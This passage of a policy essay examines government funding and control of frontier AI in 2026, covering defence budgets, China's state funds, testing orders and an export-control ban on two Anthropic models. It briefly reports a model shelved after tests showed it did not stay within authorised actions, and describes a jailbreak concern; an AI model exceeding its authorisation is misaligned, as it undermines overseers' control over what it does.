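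A state that wants military superiority, rather than protection from hackers, does face the diffusion problem. Like a factory, an army has to adapt its organisation to a new technology, including its doctrine, procurement rules and training. Analysts such as Jeffrey Ding study competition between states by looking at this gap between inventing a technology and spreading it. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the 1991 Gulf War assumes that superintelligence would reach the armed forces almost as quickly as it reached the laboratory. Cyberattacks come closest to meeting that assumption, because they need few people and no new equipment in the field.

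Research inside AI companies is harder to judge. It has weak links too, since people choose the experiments and chips limit how many can run. Demirer and his co-authors' result is therefore evidence against inferring "our research goes ten times faster" from "AI writes most of our code". But a laboratory can reorganise around its own tools more quickly than a hospital can, and it doesn't have to persuade any customers. Newer agents also take over parts of the later steps, such as preparing a pull request. If AI does some of the work that H now stands for, the ceiling in the economists' formula rises, and no survey of ordinary firms would show that happening.

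The figures refute the version of the slow-diffusion argument that says slow adoption must leave developers short of money. Between the end of 2025 and August 2026, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled. Over roughly the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose by about a fifth. The revenue is worldwide and the survey covers only American firms, but new adopters can't account for a gap that large. Existing customers must be paying for far more use, and large companies' spending on agents probably explains much of the increase. A minority of heavy users can sustain the commercial stage for some time, but it would be at risk if they cut their budgets because of the flat effect on profits that McKinsey also found. 60% of respondents expect their organisations to invest more in AI next year, while 20% say operating costs already limit how much they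 use.

### What companies keep back

Companies used to sell their best models soon after finishing them. Narayanan and Kapoor relied partly on this in their 2025 guide, which argued that AI feels faster than earlier technologies because a new capability reaches everyone at once, whereas internet access spread gradually as computers became cheaper. During 2026 the leading companies began to hold back some of what they had developed.

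Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and Amazon's cloud offered it only as a "gated research preview". In the same month, OpenAI was planning a similar staggered release of a cyber model to a small set of partners, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to April 9, 2026* (2026). OpenAI soon announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for defensive work.

On 1 September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as the first of its models to reach "Critical", the top level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. It then put the model on general sale but restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Ordinary subscribers got a model that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI later shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, after internal tests showed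 that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A filter on hacking requests would not fix that fault, because it could appear in any task.

These limits apply to outsiders. A company that withholds a model can still use it for its own research. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), complains that Anthropic allows itself to use its top model for frontier research and has said it will hinder others who try, so the frontier keeps moving while the imbalance of power grows. Howard advocates open models and his account of Anthropic's policy is hostile, but the point about internal use doesn't depend on it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house and uses it to get ahead. Real companies have given safety reasons for their restrictions, but the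 effect on outsiders could be much the same.

### A change within the commercial stage

Withholding models doesn't by itself end the commercial stage, which lasts as long as private capital and sales fund and direct frontier AI. Private money still funds it. Astra went on sale to individuals and businesses within days of its first release, without one set of abilities that most of them would never have used. Companies can also sell restricted access, as when a bank pays for early use of a model that finds flaws in its software. Drug companies and arms manufacturers have long sold products that only some buyers are allowed to purchase.

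The link between sales and the direction of AI development has loosened, though. If a company's most capable model is valuable mainly for helping to build the next one, the company has less need to design it for customers, and revenue from older or limited versions can finance internal work. Such a company would still be private and would still sell AI, but outsiders would learn less about its progress from its products. The evidence doesn't yet show that any developer has gone that far. OpenAI gave up sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and companies that sell to large customers have strong reasons to release what they safely can.

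Restrictions also change who learns about a capability first. According to The Innermost Loop, US federal agencies were testing Mythos for cyber defence by mid-April 2026, while most businesses couldn't buy it. For hacking skills, at least, security agencies have started to get access before commercial customers. A government with early access is still a tester or buyer as long as the company decides who gets it. If officials decide, by order or as a condition of release, companies may keep paying for frontier AI after losing some control over it.

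## How much national security money goes into frontier AI?

Officials can gain some control over frontier AI without paying for it. Control is hard to measure, but spending is recorded in budgets and contracts, so it is easier to test whether a state has become a leading funder.

Public money reaches AI when the state buys AI services, buys computing power for its own use, pays for research, or helps companies indirectly through land, permits, loans or investment.

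The published figures also cover different stages of spending. The president requests money, Congress appropriates it, an agency commits it by contract, and the Treasury pays the company. The amount can be reduced or eliminated at each step, and most of the large American figures for AI are still requests.

### Buying models from companies

In July 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office, which brings AI into the US armed forces, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI had won a similar one the month before. Breaking Defense (2025) put the three new awards at $600 million, split evenly, and Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) described xAI's as worth "up to" $200 million. The office's own text, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, gives each award a "$200M ceiling", which is the most the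 office may pay. The four contracts will total $800 million only if the office takes up every option.

The contracts run for two years (Bowden, 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*), so each company could expect at most about $100 million a year. That maximum would have added roughly 2% to Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, and Anthropic is unlikely to receive the full sum because of its later dispute with the Pentagon. Under the contracts, the companies adapt agents to military and administrative tasks, using models they had already built for other customers.

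The department also runs GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff the latest American commercial models. Its managers choose among products, as a large company would.

### Chips for the intelligence agencies

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had secretly approved a $9 billion request for advanced chips for the intelligence agencies, chiefly the CIA and the NSA. The agencies could not fully run the newest models on their classified systems. Officials blamed a shortage of chips and said the models needed far more computing than many experts had expected a year or two earlier, according to World Journal's *白宮祕撥90億 為情報機構AI加把勁*, a Chinese-language summary of the report. Part of the money would prepare data centres for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity.

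Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. In the meantime the administration was moving $800 million from elsewhere to get computing power sooner.

Much of this request came from the agencies' wish to use commercial products. Anthropic's Mythos, one of the models they wanted, runs on older chips but works better on the new ones. The state was paying to catch up with the companies, which already used the new hardware.

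Private capital also funds much of the computing infrastructure that the state uses. The agencies run most of their classified models on Amazon's cloud, and in 2025 Amazon announced a $50 billion plan to expand its services for the US government, as Cybersecurity Italia's *Intelligence Usa, 9 miliardi di dollari a NSA e CIA* notes. The plan is more than five times the size of the agencies' request. Amazon pays first and recovers its money through fees, so most of this spending doesn't appear in tallies of public investment until the government is billed.

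### The Pentagon's AI Arsenal

The largest figure comes from the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) includes a request for $58.5 billion for AI and a network linking the commands of the armed services. For fiscal 2024, the department requested $1.8 billion for AI and $1.4 billion for joint command and control, so the new request is about 18 times the two combined.

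Most of the increase is a single $46 billion item, spread over several years, for computing infrastructure that the department calls its "AI Arsenal". Another $6.8 billion would go toward putting AI into weapons, workflows and offices. The department also wants $2.2 billion for AI research and $2.3 billion for both Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data for commanders, and a related network for directing fire.

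The Arsenal would combine government-owned supercomputers in hardened data centres with commercial capacity for busy periods. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) also includes plans for small containerised computers for use near the front and regional centres that support a "strategic training core". The training core suggests that the department wants to train or adapt models as well as run them. Owning that capacity would make it more than a customer, but neither document includes a plan to build a model to compete with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

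Other published figures probably describe parts of the same $46 billion, so adding them to it would count money twice. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports $29.5 billion for the Arsenal, and *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* (Defence Blog) describes a procurement line that had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The Arsenal would also serve the intelligence agencies, so its funding may overlap with their $9 billion too.

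The administration put all $46 billion in a separate $350 billion package, outside the ordinary defence budget. It hoped to pass the package by reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve certain spending by simple majority. Republicans had used reconciliation in 2025 for about $150 billion of extra defence money, but this time senior Republicans objected. In June, Senate appropriators cast doubt on a second package (Novelly 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*), and the House Appropriations Committee called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" (MeriTalk, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*).

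In November the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into its regular defence bill. The committee wanted steady funding, and wrote in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not deliver its priorities. Munitions, drones and missile defence benefited. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists no money for AI infrastructure in the bill, though a summary of such a large bill could omit some.

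Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without any regular spending law, and a stopgap funds the government until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Stopgaps generally bar agencies from starting new programmes, which is a problem for a programme that had no money the year before. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a defence-technology newsletter, cites analysts who think reconciliation probably has no chance once the Democrats take over both houses in January. Adam Smith, the Democrat expected to lead the House Armed Services Committee, wants to hold all defence spending to $1 trillion, about $450 billion less than the administration requested.

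A future Congress could still fund some of the Arsenal in a regular bill. Until then, the $46 billion is evidence of what defence officials want and of how quickly their ambitions have grown.

### Research, land and loans

Congress has appropriated much smaller sums. The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave Cyber Command $250 million for AI, and gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI models and $115 million to speed up nuclear security work with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Reconciliation Package Pours Billions Into AI, Cyber Programs*. The $150 million was also meant to encourage "self-improving" models for science and engineering. That purpose is closer to frontier AI than most military AI is, but Amazon's capital spending exceeds $150 million in half a day.

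Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's main AI programme, by executive order in November 2025. The department is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories with AI models, many of them from private companies, for work on energy, science and national security. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the programme depends on what Congress gives the department. In December 2025 the department announced a little over $320 million of investments under the programme, part of which probably came from the $150 million above.

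In July 2026 the U.S. government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The same day, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, acknowledged to lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. If agencies find the $5 billion by cutting other research, AI's share of the budget will rise without any new money for science. The pledge also covers uses of AI unrelated to security.

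Indirect support is the hardest to count because much of it costs the Treasury little. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres, which private developers would pay to build, and Trump ordered faster federal permits for such projects. A company may value getting power and planning approval a year earlier more than a grant, but that gain doesn't appear in any budget.

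In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would buy a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants the company had already won. That November the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to help restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. Both deals help supply the AI industry, but neither funds a frontier model.

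The Pentagon's lending arm, the Office of Strategic Capital, could provide more money for AI. The 2025 law allowed it to lend a total of up to $200 billion, and the department has asked for $20 billion to cover the expected cost of such loans. Critical minerals and factories draw on the same money. The department also wants $1 billion for a fund that could invest in AI hardware, among many other things.

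### Next to private spending

The intelligence agencies' request is about 1.2% of the $725 billion or so that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026:

$9 billion ÷ $725 billion ≈ 0.012

At their pace in the third quarter, the four spend $9 billion in about four days and $46 billion in about three weeks.

| Kind of money | Item | Amount | Status when last reported | Share of $725 billion |
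|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Four defence contracts | Up to $0.8 billion | Awarded, with options | 0.1% |
| Computing | Chips for the intelligence agencies | $9 billion | Requested | 1.2% |
| Computing | Faster purchases for the same agencies | $0.8 billion | Being moved from other uses | 0.1% |
| Computing | AI Arsenal | $46 billion | Requested | 6.3% |
| Research | Defence AI research | $2.2 billion | Requested | 0.3% |
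| Research | Energy Department AI models | $0.15 billion | Appropriated | 0.02% |
| Research | AI in government-backed research | $5 billion | Pledged | 0.7% |
| Indirect | Stake in Intel | $8.9 billion | Agreed | 1.2% |

These percentages show only scale. The companies' total covers one calendar year, while the Arsenal money would last several years and the contracts two. It also includes construction around the world, warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, whereas the $9 billion is for a few American agencies to run models on secret data. Some of the money is on both sides of the comparison, because the fees that agencies pay Amazon help cover the cost of its data centres.

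Classified spending is a more serious gap, since this count would miss a secret programme. But the intelligence budget limits how large that spending could be. Congress appropriated $106.3 billion for all civilian and military intelligence in fiscal 2024, including salaries and satellites. Even if the agencies had spent all of it on AI, the total would be only about 15% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

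Comparing the government with all private spending may set the bar too high, though, because a government needs only enough computing for its own purposes, and most of the $725 billion serves paying customers. The Arsenal looks more substantial next to a single company. At $46 billion, it would cost about half as much as SpaceX plans to invest this year. It would make the Defense Department one of the larger owners of AI computing in the world, but not the leading funder of frontier AI. Congress has not yet approved it.

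### From patron to customer

The Defense Department was the leading funder of AI research for much of the field's history. In the late 1950s the US Navy's research office paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. In 1963 the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about $2 million for a computing project that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. The agency later supported laboratories at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Nobody was selling AI products at the time, so there was almost no private money.

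That support became less generous and more practical. From 1969 Congress required defence research to have a direct military purpose, and managers grew less willing to fund open-ended work. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on goals such as a self-driving military vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. The initiative fell well short of these goals. Some later projects were more successful, often in civilian use. A DARPA programme for a digital office assistant led to Siri, which Apple bought in 2010.

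Companies took the lead once progress came to depend on huge quantities of data and chips, which universities lacked. Neural networks improved with more of both, and internet firms had already collected them to run their own services. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In 2018 DARPA promised more than $2 billion for AI over several years. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI alone in 2019 and reportedly agreed to invest another $10 billion in 2023.

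In 2017 the US Department of Defense hired Google to help analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of Google employees protested, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract. The department was only a customer, and Google earned almost all its revenue from advertising, so losing the contract cost it very little. A university laboratory that depended on DARPA grants would have found it much harder to walk away.

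On this history, the staged account has the order right only if we start around 2012, when neural networks began to attract large commercial investment. If we start in the 1950s, the state first paid for research for military reasons, then came a commercial boom, and now the state buys from the industry.

Someone who defends the original order can answer that the early systems were nothing like frontier models and are only loosely connected to them. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, whose image-recognition program helped start the boom in 2012, relied largely on Canadian public research money. That weakens the claim that American defence money produced today's AI, but it doesn't show that AI had a purely commercial beginning, because the Canadian money was public too.

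The history does support Aschenbrenner's view that national security use of AI depends on commercial development. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies now buy models for a tiny fraction of what companies spent developing them, which is possible only because those companies expected other customers. This low price also gives officials a reason not to fund their own project, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

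### China

China's government became involved much earlier in the commercial period. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That was five years before the release of ChatGPT, which itself came before the Pentagon's frontier AI contracts.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts private AI investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times as much. The American intelligence agencies' chip request alone is nearly three-quarters of China's private investment.

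The index counts money that investors put into private companies. It leaves out what Alphabet or Alibaba spends on its own data centres, and it can miss much of what Chinese governments invest. National, provincial and city authorities run "guidance funds", which buy stakes in companies much as venture capitalists do. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, puts these funds' investment in AI companies at about $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. That averages nearly $8 billion a year, but such funds were rare before the mid-2010s, so recent annual sums must be higher.

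Newer national funds are larger. The third phase of China's main semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. A fund for AI companies was set up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. Registered capital is what shareholders have promised to pay in over time. This capital is similar in size to the Pentagon's request, but the Chinese state has already committed it.

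Total spending is less certain. In June 2025 Bank of America forecast that China's AI capital expenditure would reach 600–700 billion yuan that year, with up to 400 billion of it from government. If that was roughly right, the Chinese state may have paid for more than half, while the US government's share of computing investment was negligible. But the figure was a forecast, and it may be too high if Chinese officials label other data centres as AI projects to justify them.

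The Chinese state does not fund every Chinese AI developer. DeepSeek started with money from its founder's hedge fund. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025 from investors that included funds owned by the city of Hangzhou. City officials want jobs and tax revenue as well as technological independence, so not all of their money counts as national security spending.

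Beraja and his colleagues also found that private venture capital tended to follow government funds into companies, especially those that looked weak at the time and had local government backing. In China, then, public money often came before private money, and the two have since grown together. The American sequence, in which companies invest first and the government buys later, is not universal.

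## Has the US government taken control of frontier AI?

The US government pays for only a small share of frontier AI, but a government can control something it doesn't pay for. A drug regulator, for example, can keep a medicine off the market without funding its development. In 2026, US officials bought and tested AI models, forced one company to withdraw two models, and talked about owning shares in the developers. These actions give the government very different amounts of control.

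### Five degrees of control

| Step | What the government does | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Buys access to a model on agreed terms | Whether to sell, and everything about development |
| Testing | Examines a model before its release | Whether and when to release it |
| Restriction of access | Decides who may use a finished model | What to build next |
| Direction of research | Decides what a company trains, or stops it from training | How to run the rest of the business |
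| Ownership | Holds shares in the company or takes it over | Depends on the voting rights |

The order is only approximate at the top. A government with a 5% non-voting stake in a company would have less say over it than an examiner who could delay a release. Under the "soft" nationalisation that Aschenbrenner forecast, the government would direct research without owning the companies.

Whether a company can refuse the government also matters. The law clearly distinguishes a request from an order, but a company that needs officials' goodwill may comply with a request that has no legal force.

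### "Any lawful use"

The first clash of 2026 was over contract terms. The Defense Department wanted its AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, one of the four companies with a defence contract for frontier models, refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Procurement law defines that as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system the military buys, so the label fits a hostile foreign supplier better than an American company in a contract dispute.

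The contract was worth little to Anthropic compared with its other sales. The designation could do more harm, because other defence contractors might stop using the company's models to protect their own business. The pressure did not quickly settle the dispute, which NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, still described as ongoing in June.

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, depended on Anthropic's Mythos model and kept using it throughout, even as another part of the department treated the company as a danger. If the government had controlled Anthropic, it would have set the terms itself, but it could only punish the company for its terms.

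### Testing by agreement

The administration also had a more cooperative policy. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had signed agreements with frontier developers to test their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, does the testing.

Trump planned to extend this arrangement by executive order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the plan and its collapse on 21 May. Under the draft, a developer could ask officials whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give them up to 90 days of early access. The draft stated that nothing in the scheme authorised mandatory licensing. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in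 the air.

That morning David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had called the president. He reportedly told him that people in the industry worried voluntary review would become a licensing system and give China the lead. Trump told reporters he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

The companies' allies in Washington could evidently stop even a mild measure, but they faced opposition within the president's coalition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had urged Trump to make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, officials would get access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case. They quoted Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called this alternative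 "opaque and essentially lawless".

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, this time without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft leaked in May, whereas Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes a scaled-down version. The main visible change was that early access fell from 90 days to 30. That mattered to the companies because they release new models so often. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite one analyst's count of six releases in a recent three-month span, so with 90 days of access, examiners might have had all six at once.

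Under the signed text, which the White House published as Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early.

Lawyers and journalists disagreed about how much Trump's executive order achieved. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls it the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) stresses that companies need not share anything about their latest models. NOTUS notes that President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on returning to office, had included mandatory information-sharing.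 Trump's order was therefore weaker on paper than Biden's.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the order could let officials and a few developers keep a model within a chosen circle indefinitely, using criteria that nobody outside can check. Just Security calls this joint public and private control. The 30 days end when a developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have it to themselves. The developer would have agreed to restrict access, and the largest developers might agree gladly because it would shut out competitors. This is an argument about what the order permits, and officials have not necessarily used it that way.

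Days after the signing, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. Other reports linked the new approach to officials who wanted national security agencies to take charge of AI security. The 2 June order left participation voluntary but moved much of the judging from a civilian body that published its results to an intelligence agency that works in secret.

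### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The administration had already limited who could use a frontier model. On 30 April it blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

A much stronger intervention came on 12 June, when Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for a smaller group of customers. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

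Anthropic could not check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The department used its power over exports. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the order applied in San Francisco offices as well as abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

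On 2 June, Trump disclaimed authority for mandatory licensing only in the section that set up voluntary testing, so the disclaimer did not limit export controls, which rest on separate statutes. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block a permit system with no basis in law. Ten days after the signing, officials used existing export control law to achieve much the same effect as a permit system for one company.

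Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

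Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it also pointed out that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. That cooperation did not prevent a ban at the next step.

The ban ended in stages. In late June the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, Bove reports. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the end of the controls to 30 June and the return of both models to 1 July.

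Bove describes this as a return to the position before the ban, but Anthropic had accepted new obligations. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, set them out in a letter summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic was to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. According to GovCon Wire, Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models, help from its technical staff, and fast notice of significant jailbreaks.

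OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, without a public order, and delayed the full launch. When the preview began on 26 June, OpenAI wrote that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress has written into law. Both companies ended up dealing with officials case by case, as Frazier and Rozenshtein had feared.

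Most of this restricted access. Officials decided who could use finished models, while Anthropic still chose what to train next. The order went further in one respect, because it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A laboratory that uses its best model to build the next one would lose some research capacity if part of its staff could not use that model. The order lasted 18 days, too short for much of that effect to appear.

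### Shares for the public

Proposals for government ownership of AI companies appeared in the same weeks, mostly for economic reasons. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One proposal was a "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not take part. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reports that Trump was still exploring the idea later that month as a way to make Americans rich. In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

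A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $48 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion, close to what the Pentagon requested for its AI Arsenal. It would give the government very little control, since holders of the other 95% could outvote it. It might also weaken oversight, because the government would have a financial reason not to interrupt the company's sales. No frontier developer appears to have handed over shares.

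Other proposals separate ownership from control more deliberately. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, the business professor Sung-jae Kim mentions non-voting shares that would pass profits to citizens, and "golden shares" that would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. A golden share could let a government influence the direction of research at almost no cost.

In Kim's historical example, a security project came first and a civilian public utility grew out of it, which is a different order from the staged account. During the First World War the US government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make ingredients for explosives. Henry Ford bid for the site in 1921, but Congress turned him down. Congress later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, which extended public control over electricity.

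In the autumn, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. Aschenbrenner also expects the state to take charge of something like a weapon, but so that the US can build it before China does, while Ackerman is mainly concerned with the power of the owners at home. Nationalisation for Ackerman's reasons would put a state in charge of frontier AI without confirming Aschenbrenner's forecast of a race with China.

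### The accord and the Force

On 29 September Trump announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, but Trump described it as "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). He signed the order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" the same day. At the event, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

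The accord doesn't reach even the testing step, because the auditors work for the companies. It looks weaker given that OpenAI had just shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its own safety tests, a stricter measure than anything the government asked for that day.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks, whose phone call preceded the cancellation in May. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

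Its name and chairman suggest something like Aschenbrenner's Project, but its assigned work is different. Trump asked it to coordinate federal policy and to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. It is not a research laboratory, and the administration has disclosed no budget for it. Within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, it must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for, which is still undecided.

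Still, it matters that an intelligence chief is responsible for the report. The head of a civilian agency might begin with consumers or jobs, but Clayton oversees agencies that already want Anthropic's models and the chips to run them. If his report recommends binding rules, intelligence officials will probably have shaped them.

### After the midterms

The Democrats won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats in the elections of 3 November, with some races still uncalled, according to Novak in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. They will take control of both chambers in January 2027.

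Two days after the vote, the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton's. It is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying in the announcement that "American innovators" would continue to power the technology. The task force is a security measure and leaves the companies in control of their AI.

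The new majorities can hold hearings, demand documents and attach conditions to spending. Engadget and Novak both expect investigations into how the technology companies dealt with Trump. Passing laws will be harder, because Trump can veto them until January 2029 and the Democrats are far short of the two-thirds needed to override him. The interventions of 2026 came from the executive branch, and the next ones probably will too because the government is divided.

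Mandatory rules have an unusual mix of supporters. Anthropic wants a statute, and Just Security reports that an OpenAI executive told Politico the company would push for compulsory evaluations. Bannon's group has also asked for compulsory testing. The president, by contrast, has preferred deals and, when alarmed, sudden orders.

### Did the security state arrive on time?

| Date in 2026 | Event | Step on the scale | Could the company refuse? |
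|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Pentagon demands "any lawful use" and labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk; the NSA keeps using its model | Purchase | Yes, at a cost |
| 30 April | Administration blocks the expansion of Project Glasswing | Restriction of access | Unclear |
| By May | Developers agree to testing by CAISI | Testing | Yes |
| 21 May | Trump calls off the first order on early access | Testing, not carried out | |
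| 2 June | Trump signs the order with a 30-day period | Testing, with a say over early users | Yes |
| June–July | Trump and Altman discuss public stakes | Ownership, proposed only | Yes |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Restriction of access | No |
| Late June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners | Restriction of access | Officially a request |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the ban on conditions | Testing, with a ban in reserve | Only by risking a new ban |
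| 29 September | Companies sign the White House accord | None | Yes |
| 4 October | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | None yet | |
| 5 November | Justice Department creates its task force | None | |

On one reading, the security state has arrived roughly when Aschenbrenner said it would. He expected frightening demonstrations to turn the mood in Washington sombre in 2026/27. Mythos's hacking ability was such a demonstration, and on the day the Fable ban ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner also expected officials to act late and crudely, which fits a letter that took effect at once and gave no details. He predicted that companies would consent "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 fits that description.

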